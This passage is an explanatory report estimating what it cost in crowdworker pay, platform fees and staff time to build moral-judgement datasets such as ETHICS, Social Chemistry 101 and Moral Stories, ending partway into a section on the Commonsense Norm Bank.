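# The cost and scale of producing moral-judgement training datasets

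## What a moral-judgement dataset consists of and what its labels cost to make

A moral-judgement dataset is a collection of short texts, each describing something a person does or a situation they face, with a human verdict on each one. Researchers use these datasets to train language models to give moral verdicts closer to human ones, and then to test the models. The people who supply the verdicts are usually paid, but the total cost is hard to work out because many dataset builders published the size of their dataset without saying what it cost.

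An entry in a moral-judgement dataset starts with a text, or *situation*, such as "running a blender at 5am". An annotator reads it and records a judgement, perhaps "rude", or "wrong" if the form offers only "wrong" and "not wrong". Each recorded judgement is a *label*. Often several people judge the same text before the builders settle on a final label. The text and its final label make up an *example*, which is a finished dataset entry. In Social Chemistry 101, one of the best-known datasets, workers wrote the judgement as a sentence, "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", which the builders call a *rule of thumb*.

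Four datasets come up often in this field. ETHICS has a little over 130,000 examples, Social Chemistry 101 has about 292,000 rules of thumb for 104,000 situations, Moral Stories has 12,000 short narratives, and the Commonsense Norm Bank has 1.7 million judgements. These totals are a poor guide to how much work went into each dataset, because a one-sentence rule and a whole story each count as one entry.

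Most of the labels come from *crowdworkers*, who take paid tasks through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. *Trained annotators* learn a coding scheme and then apply it for weeks as employees. The word "experts" in a paper usually refers to them. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), a project that labelled text for prosocial qualities, a staffing agency supplied two groups of four people, who worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks. They started at $15 an hour, and one group, which worked fast and agreed well, moved up to $18. That works out to 1,360 hours and between $20,400 and $22,440 in wages, before bonuses and any agency fees. *Philosopher annotators*, who have graduate or professional training in moral philosophy, are much rarer.

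### From situation to finished example

The first step is to collect situations to judge. Builders can pay people to write them or copy existing text from a source such as an online forum. Copying is cheap per text, but when the texts builders want are rare, someone has to read many others to find them. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, had crowdworkers check Reddit comments against eight norms, such as those against bigotry and personal attacks. They estimated that only 6.25% of comments in 2016 broke any of the eight, so workers would have found about one violation in every 16 randomly chosen comments. They therefore ran 97 automatic classifiers over the comments first and sent workers only those that at least 80 classifiers had flagged. Roughly one in five of these was a violation.

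Workers then have to qualify. Park and colleagues gave each newcomer 30 practice comments, showed the correct answer after each one, and treated the last ten as a test. They paid everyone $1.50 for this, and 8 of the 20 people in the pilot passed, which works out to $3.75 per admitted worker. For *EGONORMIA*, a benchmark of social norms in first-person videos, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) paid $1.00 per person for screening and admitted 33% of 350 people, or about $3 per admitted worker. Other projects test more lightly. In *Interpretation modeling* (2023), which collected labels on the moral judgements implicit in sentences, workers could start as soon as they passed an automatically marked test on the instructions.

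Labelling is quick and repetitive. A worker gets a batch of texts and picks an answer for each. Because one worker can make a mistake, builders then pay other annotators to judge the same items, which is called *relabelling*. Park and colleagues had three workers judge each comment, and EgoNormia required two validators per question.

Much of this work never reaches the finished dataset. Rezaei and colleagues began with 4,446 candidate questions and released 1,853, a *retention rate* of 42%. Two annotators had to agree on the best action in a scene, and a further check removed 15% of the questions that passed. In *POQue* (2022), a dataset about events in stories, the team discarded all the work of 26 crowdworkers. Ten had made no honest attempt. The other 16 had tried but kept misreading the instructions, and the team still paid them.

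All of these steps take staff time, which papers seldom include in their reported costs. Three papers describe such work but don't give its cost. Park and colleagues labelled about 1,600 comments themselves to calibrate their classifiers and check their workers. Rezaei and colleagues reconciled the annotators' disagreements by hand. The *POQue* team read every worker's first 10 to 30 answers and sent back corrections.

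### The cost of one kept example

The steps fit into one formula:

**cost per kept example = (w + n × t) × h × (1 + f) ÷ r + F ÷ N**

Here *w* is the time to write a situation, *n* the number of people who label it, *t* the time per label, *h* the hourly pay, *f* the platform's fee as a fraction of pay, and *r* the retention rate. *F* stands for fixed costs (staff, screening, pilot runs) and *N* for the number of examples released. Dividing by *r* spreads the cost of discarded items over the ones that are kept. This assumes that builders pay for all the work on an item before discarding it, which overstates the cost if they discard bad items early.

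An example with assumed round numbers shows how the terms combine. If a situation takes two minutes to write and five people each spend 12 seconds labelling it, the item takes three minutes of work. At $12 an hour, that work costs 60 cents, and a fee of one third raises the cost to 80 cents. If half the items are kept, each one kept costs $1.60. Fixed costs of $10,000 spread over 10,000 kept examples add $1 each, for a total of $2.60 per example.

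A single label in this example costs 5.3 cents, including the fee. Each kept example costs nearly fifty times as much, so a reader who sees only "five cents a label" in a paper will badly underestimate the bill. If only one term changes at a time, the cost per kept example falls to $1.53 when the builders take the situations from a forum and pay nothing for writing, rises to $4.20 when only a quarter of the items are kept, and falls to $1.70 when there are ten times as many examples with the same fixed costs.

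Real projects show the same gap. The *Twitter Job/Employment Corpus* (2019), which covers employment rather than morals, used crowdworkers, who earned $1.00 for each batch of 40 tweets plus five repeats inserted to catch careless answers, or 2.2 cents per judgement. Five workers labelled each of the 50 batches, for a total of $250 before bonuses and fees. All five agreed on 1,297 of the roughly 2,000 tweets, so each unanimously labelled tweet cost about 19 cents, almost nine times the price of a judgement.

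The cost of EgoNormia can be estimated in a similar way. Rezaei and colleagues report 3,095 annotations at $0.40 each, which comes to $1,238, and screening added $350. Assuming Prolific's current academic fee of one third, the crowd work cost about $2,117, or $1.14 per released question. This is probably a minimum, because the reported count comes to fewer than two annotations per released question, although the procedure called for two, and the estimate leaves out the researchers' time and the language model that drafted the answer options.

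### Why price follows seconds

Crowdwork pays by the piece, but a careful requester (whoever posts the task) sets the piece rate by timing a pilot and multiplying by a target wage. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) uses a simple version of this calculation, with a piece rate of five cents plus 17 cents for every estimated minute of reading, assuming 250 words a minute.

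Three prices from work close to moral judgement illustrate the point. Two are real payments, and the third is from an invented case study in *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a framework for documenting annotation work. The case study gives a rate of $6.25 for 40 tweets in 15 minutes, which reflects what a group of researchers at Google and elsewhere thought was decent pay.

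| Task | Pay per judgement | Time per judgement | Implied hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a Reddit comment against eight norms (Park and colleagues) | 5 cents | 9.66 seconds (pilot median) | $18.60 |
| Rate a tweet for toxicity (Díaz and colleagues, hypothetical) | 15.6 cents | 22.5 seconds | $25.00 |
| Judge the best action in a video (Rezaei and colleagues) | 40 cents | 76 seconds (median) | $18.95 |

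Annotators earned eight times as much for a video judgement as for a Reddit comment (40 cents against 5), but the video judgement took about eight times as long, so the two projects paid almost the same per second. For each 40-cent judgement, an EgoNormia annotator had to watch a clip, choose an action with its justification, and mark which of the alternatives were sensible. With fees (20% assumed for Mechanical Turk, a third for Prolific), the cost rises to 6 cents per Reddit comment and 53 cents per video judgement.

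A quarter of the judgements in Park and colleagues' pilot took 17 seconds or more. Someone who took 17 seconds for every judgement would have earned about $10.60 an hour, short of the team's $15 target, so hourly pay calculated from the median time overstates what slower workers earn.

Labelling a batch of the job tweets cost $1.00, against $6.25 for a batch of about the same size in Díaz and colleagues' imagined example. Quicker reading, a lower wage or both could explain the difference, but the prices alone don't show which. Cheap moral labels are nearly always made quickly. At $15 an hour, ten seconds of work costs 4 cents and five minutes costs $1.25. A dataset built at a few cents a label therefore records first reactions, which is fine for the blender case but more worrying for a hard decision about a dying parent.

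### What platforms charge

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace behind much of this literature, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *FAQs*. Its *Pricing* page last listed a fee of 20% of whatever the requester chose to pay, plus another 20% for any task that ten or more people were to complete. The minimum fee was one cent per assignment, so a one-cent label bought on its own cost two cents in total, which is one reason to buy labels in batches. *Fast, Cheap, and Unethical?*, an article on paying survey respondents, reports that the fee for larger studies rose from 10% to 40% in July 2015.

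The extra 20% could matter for moral-judgement datasets, because a builder may want many opinions on one text. In the GPT-4 pipeline study, 40 workers coded each abstract, and the average cost was $16.94, of which the workers received $12.10. At the basic rate, the total would have been $14.52 for the same pay.

Prolific is still running and charges more. Its *What is your pricing?* lists a fee of 33.3% for universities and non-profits and 42.857% for companies, on bonuses as well as basic pay. Requesters must offer at least $8 an hour, and the recommended minimum is $12. Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time people actually took, so researchers can't get round the minimum by underestimating how long a task takes. It also advises paying data annotators above the usual rate for their skills. MobLab is a smaller competitor, and its *How Study Costs and Service Fees are Calculated*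 lists a fee of 25% for academic users and 33% for industry, with the same $8 minimum.

Commercial developers might not use open marketplaces. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that AI laboratories now tend to rely on specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts. Some of the crowd's labels may also come from AI models. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* cites a 2023 Swiss study in which as many as 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used AI models to do their tasks.

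### Are the low prices just low pay?

One objection to comparing prices is that crowd labels are cheap because crowdworkers are poorly paid. The best-known evidence comes from Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. They logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between 2014 and 2017, using a browser plugin the workers had chosen to install. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

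The average requester in the same data, however, paid $11.58 an hour. The two figures are consistent because low-paying requesters posted far more of the work, and because workers spent unpaid time searching for tasks, doing tasks that requesters rejected, and starting tasks they never submitted. Díaz and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. At that ratio, a requester who pays $12 for an hour of task time is paying about $9.20 for each hour the worker spends.

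The main empirical reply is *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?* (Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023). It surveyed stratified random samples of American workers, 4,094 people over two surveys. Earlier critics had often relied on volunteers. Respondents said it was possible to earn more than $10 an hour and they would not give up the flexibility for less than $25. Most did not find the work stressful or the requesters abusive.

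Moss and colleagues had a better sample than Hara and colleagues, but they asked a different question, which was what a person *can* earn. They concede that this wording may push the answers up. They covered only the United States, some years after Hara and colleagues. All of them work for CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk, which they disclose. A skilled American worker could quite possibly have made $10 an hour on a platform where the typical logged worker made $2.

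Other replies defend the low pay. One is that workers agreed to it, and that a just wage is whatever both sides agree to without force or fraud. Another is that most workers do not depend on the money for necessities. *Fast, Cheap, and Unethical?* presents both defences and the answers to them, that agreement proves little unless markets cannot exploit people, and that roughly 40% of Mechanical Turk workers took surveys to make ends meet. Williamson (2016), in *On the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research*, likewise found that many participants worked long hours to cover basic needs. Kauffman (2026), who worked on the platform full time after an illness kept her at home, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that she had "no meaningful choice".

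*Fast, Cheap, and Unethical?* argues that better pay, combined with a preference for workers of high reputation, would attract more professional survey-takers, who have seen the questions before. In one study it cites, 85% of the most productive 1% of workers had already seen the trolley problem, the standard dilemma about killing one person to save five. This is a data quality problem for anyone collecting moral judgements, but it is a reason to limit how much each person does, as Rezaei and colleagues did with a cap of 200 annotations each, rather than to pay people less.

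Low pay on a platform does not show that a particular dataset builder paid badly. Published academic rates vary widely. Workers on *Interpretation modeling* could earn between $7.50 and $15 an hour, *POQue* aimed to pay $10 to $12, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of subjective labelling, paid $12 and topped up the rate when the work ran longer than expected. Label prices are comparable only at the same wage, since the same ten-second label costs about half a cent at $2 an hour and 4 cents at $15.

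### Measuring agreement

Builders mostly judge the quality of labels by *agreement*, or how often annotators give the same answer. Raw agreement is the percentage of items on which they match. It overstates the quality of labels when one answer is much more common than the other, because two people who click "not wrong" nearly every time will match on most items without reading them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each answer, then kappa = (*p* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives invented results for two annotators who label two sets of 100 situations.

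| | Balanced set | Mostly harmless set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "wrong" | 45 | 5 |
| Both say "not wrong" | 45 | 85 |
| Only annotator A says "wrong" | 5 | 5 |
| Only annotator B says "wrong" | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the harmless set, each annotator says "wrong" 10% of the time. By chance, both would say "wrong" on 1% of items (0.1 × 0.1) and "not wrong" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which add up to the 82%. The annotators agree on 90 items in each set, but in the harmless set they showed much less ability to identify the same items as wrong. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It can also treat "slightly wrong" against "very wrong" as a smaller disagreement than "fine" against "very wrong".

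A published agreement figure also depends on how the builders chose their annotators and items. Park and colleagues admitted only workers whose test answers reached 0.7 on Cronbach's alpha, another reliability score, against the researchers' own answers. The pilot workers' labels then matched the first author's at 0.86. This is good evidence that the workers had learned the scheme, but much weaker evidence that people in general see those comments the same way, since the test had already excluded anyone who saw them differently. Dropping the items on which annotators disagree has a similar effect, and it removes the *contested situations*, on which informed people disagree.

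### What people think and what is right

Suppose that 95 out of 100 annotators call it wrong to run the blender at 5am. The label "wrong" can be read *descriptively*, to mean that these people, or people like them, disapprove, or *normatively*, to mean that running the blender at that hour is wrong. The annotators' agreement bears very differently on these two claims.

Agreement among annotators is close to being the fact that the descriptive claim asserts, and the remaining worry is whether the annotators resemble the population the builder cares about. For the normative claim, agreement is only evidence, and its strength depends on why people agree. They may all have noticed the sleeping neighbours, or they may share a prejudice, and large majorities have approved of some terrible things. Training the annotators does not settle who is right either. Díaz and colleagues describe a project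 on Twitter images posted by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which trained graduate students of social work read the images quite differently from people with ties to the community. Even perfect agreement within each group would not have shown whose reading to trust.

Agreement still has some value in ethics, and it would be strange to ignore it on plain cases where people of very different backgrounds reach the same verdict. But a builder who wants normative labels needs reasons as well as votes, and reasons take time to write and check, which raises *t* in the cost formula.

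A builder who wants descriptive labels needs more people, which raises *n*. If a population splits 60 to 40 on a situation, an estimate of that split has a margin of error of about 43 percentage points with a random sample of five people, and about 10 points with a hundred. At the 5.3 cents a label assumed earlier, a hundred labels for one situation cost $5.33, and five cost 27 cents. Díaz and colleagues describe the common practice of releasing only the majority label as the "ground truth". This makes a 60–40 split look the same as a unanimous verdict, and unless the builder has kept the individual labels, anyone who later wants to know the split has to pay for new ones.

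## Builders' own records: ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories

ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories all appeared in 2020, and their builders relied on paid crowdworkers for most of the writing and labelling. None of the three papers gives a price per example, so the costs have to be estimated. An ETHICS example cost about 41 cents, based on a grant of known size. A story in Moral Stories cost an estimated $1.75 to $5.25, based on a reported hourly wage. No wage or grant figure is available for Social Chemistry 101, but its builders describe the work in enough detail for a rough estimate of 60 cents to $1.20 per rule of thumb. The last two estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how long each task took.

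### ETHICS: what workers wrote and checked

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built ETHICS to test whether language models know basic moral concepts (*Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, 2020). In spring 2020 they collected examples for five tasks: justice, virtue, deontology (duties, and excuses for not meeting them), utilitarianism (which of two situations is more pleasant) and commonsense morality (whether an action is clearly wrong). The five tasks have 134,420 examples in total.

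Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote most of the text. In one part of the justice task, a worker described how someone usually treats another person, then gave two reasonable and two unreasonable reasons for making an exception. In the virtue task, a worker picked two character traits and wrote a pair of almost identical situations to illustrate them. In one pair, a woman gets too much change from a clerk and either knowingly leaves with it or returns it at once.

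The close wording of the matched pairs prevents a model from finding the answer by spotting a giveaway word. For the virtue examples, the team also told workers to avoid obvious clues, such as "brag" for an arrogant person or "donated" for a generous one. These requirements slow the writing, and the team lists matched pairs among the expensive practices it adopted.

Workers had to pass a qualification test before they could write for ETHICS. The test for the utilitarianism task asked them whether each of five proposed rankings was good. One wrongly ranked being laid off from a coffee shop above working there. The web forms also blocked texts that were too short. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how many people took these tests, whether they were paid for taking them, or how many workers contributed to the dataset.

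Other workers then relabelled the examples, and the team kept those with enough agreement. The number of relabellers varied by task. In the table below, the last column is calculated from the other two, and the rest comes from the paper.

| Task | Examples released | Workers per item | Judgements behind the released examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 26,547 | 5 | 133,000 |
| Virtue | 38,000 | 3, each judging 10 candidate traits per situation | 228,000 |
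| Deontology | 25,296 | 5 | 126,000 |
| Utilitarianism | 22,818 | 7 | 160,000 |
| Commonsense, short texts | about 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 |
| Commonsense, long texts | about 11,000 | none (taken from Reddit, with users' votes) | 0 |

The 38,000 examples in the virtue row come from only 7,600 situations, because each situation comes with five traits and each pairing of a situation with a trait counts as one example. Three workers each judged ten candidate traits per situation, which makes 30 judgements, half of them on traits that the team then left out.

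The total is about 0.7 million judgements, or 0.6 million if the unused virtue traits don't count. The true number must be higher, since workers also judged the examples the team threw away. The ordinary test set went through another round of agreement checks. Ten workers in India also relabelled each short commonsense example in that test set to check for cultural differences. If half of the 3,885 commonsense test examples were short, this added about 19,000 judgements, possibly at Mechanical Turk's higher fee for tasks with ten or more workers.

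The paper does not give the number of discarded examples, and nobody can recover it from the released files. The team wrote in the datasheet, a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, that they did not save the raw data. The retention rate *r* in the cost formula is therefore unknown.

### What the $55,000 grant paid for

The same datasheet includes a question about how the data collectors were compensated. Hendrycks and colleagues answered that most of the data came through Mechanical Turk and referred readers to the main document for details. Neither the main document nor the appendices give a pay rate, although the appendices reproduce the forms the workers filled in.

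The acknowledgements are more useful because they credit a charitable fund with paying for the dataset. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), a report on one round of grants, lists $55,000 to Dan Hendrycks for "A human value modeling benchmark". The entry doesn't use the name ETHICS, but the recipient, the description and the payout date of 15 April 2020 all fit. The grant was restricted to this project. Adam Gleave, who wrote the entry, said the money would in particular pay contractors on platforms such as Mechanical Turk to write and validate question-answer pairs.

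The $55,000 grant works out to 41 cents for each of the 134,420 examples, or about 45 cents if we exclude the long Reddit texts, which needed no paid writing or voting. Divided by 0.6 to 0.7 million judgements, the grant comes to 8 to 9 cents per judgement. That amount also has to cover the writing, so a single relabel must have cost less if the grant paid for everything. If the team discarded a fifth of the items after relabelling, the cost per judgement drops to about 6 cents.

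The full cost was probably not exactly $55,000. A grant entry records what a funder awarded before the work was finished, and the final bill could have been higher or lower. Data collection may also have begun before the payout in the middle of that spring. Hendrycks held two fellowships, from the US National Science Foundation and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, and a further National Science Foundation award supported the research. This funding presumably covered at least some of the staff time spent designing forms, writing tests and cleaning data.

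Staff time could raise the figure noticeably. In another entry in the same report, Gleave says that US universities typically offer PhD students at least $40,000 a year. If we assume that one student worked on the dataset for six months, their time would cost $20,000 and add 15 cents to the cost of each example. The paper has seven authors, so the total for staff time could be higher.

Workers may not have received the whole grant. Mechanical Turk's basic fee of 20% would have left at most about $45,800 for pay. The words "in particular" in the grant entry also allow for other spending on the benchmark.

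A rough estimate suggests that the grant could have paid for all the crowd work. If each relabel took ten seconds, close to the median for the Reddit comments in Park and colleagues' pilot, and every worker earned $10 an hour, relabelling would have cost about $23,000 with the fee. That would have left about $32,000 for writing. A writing task usually produced several examples, so the released dataset needed roughly 27,000 to 45,000 tasks. The remaining money would have paid for three and a half to six minutes of work on each, which seems reasonable for a handful of matched sentences.

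At $15 an hour, the same sum buys only one and a half to two and a half minutes of writing per task. That looks too short, especially as the calculation leaves out discarded work. So the grant could plausibly have covered the full cost of crowdsourcing if workers earned around $10 an hour. If they earned much more, they worked very quickly or the team had other funding.

The money was also meant more for a test than for teaching material. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ETHICS as large enough to probe what a trained model already knows but too small to teach moral knowledge properly. If costs rose in proportion, a dataset ten times as large would have cost $550,000, about as much as all the grants listed for that round combined. Gleave worried that if a model predicted human moral judgements well, people might wrongly conclude that the problem of teaching values to machines was solved.

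### Social Chemistry 101: 137 workers and no pay rate

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) built *Social Chemistry 101* without paying anyone to write situations. They took 104,000 from existing text: 62,000 titles of posts on two Reddit forums, 30,000 sentences from a collection of short stories, and 12,000 headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. They needed workers to supply the norms behind each situation and describe each norm in detail.

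The work had three steps. In the first, three workers marked the people mentioned in each situation, so that later answers could refer to the right person. In the second, a worker wrote one to five rules of thumb for the situation. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules included "It is unacceptable to injure a person" and "It is OK to want to take revenge". Workers wrote 292,000 rules, averaging 2.8 per situation and ten words each.

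In the last step, which the team calls a breakdown, a worker separated the action in the rule from the judgement on it and filled in 12 attributes. These include how bad the action is, whether it is legal, how much cultural pressure people feel about it, and what share of people would probably agree with the rule. For the last attribute, the worker guesses at public opinion, which is much cheaper than asking the public.

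Workers on Social Chemistry 101 completed 365,000 breakdowns, or 1.25 per rule, so at least three-quarters of the rules must have had only one. The extra breakdowns were used to study how much annotators vary, including on 400 rules that were each judged by 50 people. In ETHICS, by contrast, three to seven people checked each paid item. Most of the money for Social Chemistry 101 must have gone on covering many rules, and the recorded attributes for a typical rule are one person's opinion.

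#### Screening and supervision

The team put more effort into choosing and supervising workers than into relabelling. Newcomers first took a paid qualification, with a quiz on each of the writing guidelines and a manual review of some sample rules. Those who passed entered a staging pool, where they could work on only a few situations and the team read every rule they wrote. Once they joined the main group, the team spot-checked each batch, sent all workers feedback and kept adding clarifications to the instructions.

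A person had to read the rules because the guidelines concern meaning. A rule should apply beyond the case that inspired it, so "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" is too specific. But "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague, and the team preferred "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores". A program can check that a sentence contains enough words, as the ETHICS forms did, but in 2020 it could not easily have judged whether a rule was too specific or too vague.

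The work was done by 137 people. On average, each wrote about 2,130 rules, completed 2,660 breakdowns and marked the people in 2,280 situations. The paper doesn't give the distribution, but some probably did far more than others, since output on crowdwork platforms tends to be uneven.

Each worker wrote so many rules that thorough screening adds little to the cost of each rule. Assuming vetting cost $100 for each of the 137 workers, it would add less than 5 cents per rule. Vetting the people who failed would add more, but Forbes and colleagues don't report how many there were.

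It also makes these workers hard to classify. They were paid by the task, as crowdworkers are, but they had a probation period, regular feedback and practice on thousands of items. In some respects they resemble the trained annotators of *Annotator in the Loop* more than someone who labels only a few comments. A comparison that treats all "crowd" labels as the work of untrained annotators would misdescribe this dataset.

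#### An estimate from assumed times

Forbes and colleagues give no pay rate in the paper or its appendices. They thank several funders, including the National Science Foundation, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Allen Institute for AI, but don't say how much any of them contributed to annotation. Any total cost therefore has to be estimated from assumed annotation times and an assumed wage.

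The estimate below assumes pay of $15 an hour, because later in the same year the Moral Stories team, which included three of the same researchers, reported paying at least that much. The estimate also adds Mechanical Turk's 20% fee and allows five to ten seconds per attribute for the breakdowns.

| Step | Times done (reported or calculated) | Assumed time each | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
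| Mark the people in a situation | 312,000 | 10–20 seconds | $15,600–$31,200 |
| Write a rule of thumb | 292,000 | 30–60 seconds | $43,800–$87,600 |
| Break down a rule | 365,000 | 1–2 minutes | $109,500–$219,000 |
| Total | | | $168,900–$337,800 |

This comes to between 58 cents and $1.16 per rule, or 39 to 77 cents at $10 an hour. The totals imply that the average worker spent 68 to 137 hours, which is believable for a long-running project with a regular team, though this is only a weak check on the assumptions.

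The split between the steps is probably more reliable than the total. Under these assumptions, about two-thirds of the money went on breakdowns, because each breakdown has a dozen parts and the average rule had more than one. On the same assumptions, collecting only the sentences, including the marking of people, would have cost around 20 to 40 cents each. Workers flagged 2% of rules as confusing, vague or low quality and skipped them, but Forbes and colleagues report no overall retention rate, so the total amount of discarded work is unknown.

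### Moral Stories: a wage without a price per story

Moral Stories is the smallest of the three datasets, but it has by far the longest entries written by crowdworkers. Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) asked Mechanical Turk workers to write narratives with two possible endings. Each has seven sentences, which give a norm, a situation, an intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. In one story, the norm is that it is good to rescue an animal, and Jan wants a dog. She can adopt one from the county shelter and save its life, or buy one from a puppy mill and contribute to the mistreatment of animals.

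Emelin and colleagues let the worker choose a norm from a set drawn from Social Chemistry 101, with the controversial ones left out, so the worker did not have to invent one. The team therefore reused norms that the earlier project had already paid for.

The remaining six sentences together average about 82 words and punctuation marks. Workers had to make both actions fulfil the same intention, so Jan had to end up with a dog either way. They had to avoid morally loaded words such as "steal" in the actions, and they could not create the immoral action by just negating the moral one. Both consequences had to concern the same person or group. Before submitting, workers were supposed to be able to answer yes to all 12 statements on a checklist.

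Workers had to complete a qualification round. The team regularly reviewed a portion of each worker's stories and sent feedback, and it removed workers who ignored the feedback and kept submitting poor work. Workers could also ask the study's main author questions by email or on Slack. The team later had some of the most productive writers rate actions, consequences and norms generated by language models. It called these writers "expert workers", meaning crowdworkers with a good record on the task rather than trained annotators.

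Contributors submitted about 14,000 stories between June and September 2020, and 12,000 (about 86%) remained after a validation round. The finished dataset has 130 contributors, who averaged 92 stories each.

#### How the team set pay

Emelin and colleagues are the most open about wages. They say in the main text that workers earned more than $15 an hour on average. In the ethics section, they explain that they monitored the median completion time for each batch, including the qualification and evaluation rounds, and adjusted the reward so that the median worker always earned more than $15 an hour. They note that this was roughly double the US minimum wage.

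Moral Stories reports neither the reward for writing a story nor the median time it took. The reward changed between batches, so there may never have been a single figure to report.

A cost range therefore needs an assumed time. Five minutes seems close to the minimum for six sentences written to a long list of rules, and 15 minutes allows for some thought and revision. The arithmetic at $15 an hour is as follows:

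| | 5 minutes a story | 15 minutes a story |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per story written | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| Pay for 14,000 stories | $17,500 | $52,500 |
| With a 20% platform fee | $21,000 | $63,000 |
| Cost per kept story (12,000) | $1.75 | $5.25 |

For any assumed time per story, these figures are minimums because the reported wage was more than $15. The figures also exclude validation. Emelin and colleagues don't say how many people validated each story, but a single reader who spent one minute on every story would add 35 cents per kept story. Discarded stories raise the cost by about 17%, whereas assuming 15 minutes per story instead of five triples it.

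Supervision may have been a larger share of the cost for Moral Stories than for the other two projects. If one PhD student worked full time on Moral Stories for its 12 weeks, at the $40,000 a year that Gleave mentions, the cost would be about $9,200, or 77 cents a story. The same amount spread over the rules in Social Chemistry 101 would add only 3 cents per rule.

### Why the three prices are not comparable

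An ETHICS example cost 41 cents, while a story in Moral Stories cost several dollars. The price of an example depends on what the builders counted as one, so the lower price doesn't by itself make ETHICS the best value.

Moral Stories is the clearest example. Emelin and colleagues turn each story into two test items for judging whether an action is moral and four for judging whether a consequence fits an action. If they had described the dataset as 48,000 consequence items instead of 12,000 stories, the same spending would come to between 44 cents and $1.31 per item, with no extra writing.

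The effect is even larger for Social Chemistry 101, in which Forbes and colleagues count more than 4.5 million annotations. On the estimate above, the same spending works out to 4 to 8 cents per annotation, 58 cents to $1.16 per rule, or $1.62 to $3.25 per situation. In ETHICS, a single virtue task in which a worker wrote two situations produced ten examples, because each situation appears with five traits.

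The human work behind each unit also differs. Relabelling an ETHICS example takes a quick choice about text someone else wrote. For a rule of thumb, a worker had to think up a sentence, and usually one person supplied its attributes. A story takes much more composition but very little moral judgement, because the instructions already specified which action was moral. The writer of Jan's story, for example, had to think of a way to break a given norm but didn't have to decide whether puppy mills are wrong.

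Which kind of data is worth paying for depends on its use. Five people's agreement on a short text is better evidence than one person's story for checking whether a model's verdicts match common opinion. A story is more useful for teaching a model to find an acceptable way of getting something done, because it contains a goal and two ways to reach it. The datasets are somewhat easier to compare by worker time per item. At $15 an hour, the ETHICS grant would pay for about a minute and a half of work per paid example, compared with two to four minutes for a rule and six to 17 for a kept story.

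The table shows each figure and where it comes from. Figures marked "assumed" rest on an assumed time and, for Social Chemistry 101, also on an assumed wage. The costs cover only crowd work, except that the ETHICS grant may also have paid for other things.

| | ETHICS | Social Chemistry 101 | Moral Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 134,420 examples (calculated from reported task totals) | 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations (reported) | 12,000 stories (reported) |
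| Workers | No number in the paper | 137 (reported) | 130 (reported) |
| Hourly pay | No rate in the paper | No rate in the paper; $15 (assumed) | More than $15 (reported) |
| Retention rate | No rate in the paper | No rate in the paper | About 86% (calculated) |
| Total cost | $55,000 grant (reported) | $169,000–$338,000 (assumed) | $21,000–$63,000 (assumed) |
| Cost per kept example | $0.41 per example (calculated) | $0.58–$1.16 per rule (assumed) | $1.75–$5.25 per story (assumed) |

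## Judgements collected without paying for each one: the Commonsense Norm Bank and forum votes

Dataset builders can avoid paying for a new verdict on every text by reusing verdicts that someone else has paid for, copying votes that people cast for free on internet forums, or persuading volunteers to answer questions on a website. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) reused existing verdicts to assemble the 1.7 million entries of the Commonsense Norm Bank. They used it to train Delphi, a language model that gives a moral verdict on a short description of a situation.

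### How the Norm Bank reached 1.7 million

Jiang and colleagues drew nearly all the Norm Bank's entries from four datasets: Social Chemistry 101, the short commonsense examples in ETHICS, Moral Stories, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of social media posts that crowdworkers had marked for offensiveness and stereotypes. They kept the crowdworkers' judgements unchanged and put everything into question-and-answer form. In the free-form format, the input is an action and the output is a verdict such as "it's rude". In the yes/no format, the input is a moral claim and the output is agreement or disagreement. A small set of comparisons, in which the model selects the more acceptable of two actions, came from a fifth dataset, SCRUPLES.

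Jiang and colleagues turned each action in Moral Stories into six entries. In one story, Mike has failed a big test at school and wants to work off his frustration, so he goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags. One entry contains only the action, another adds the failed test, and a third adds Mike's intention as well. The other three phrase these as questions, such as "Is Mike going to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags ok?" All six have the verdict "It's fine". With two actions per story, 12,000 stories became 144,000 entries.

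A rule of thumb from Social Chemistry 101 could also become six entries, four free-form and two yes/no. For example, one yes/no entry paired "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" with the answer "yes". Partly automatic rules reversed the judgement to produce the other, "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", with the answer "no".

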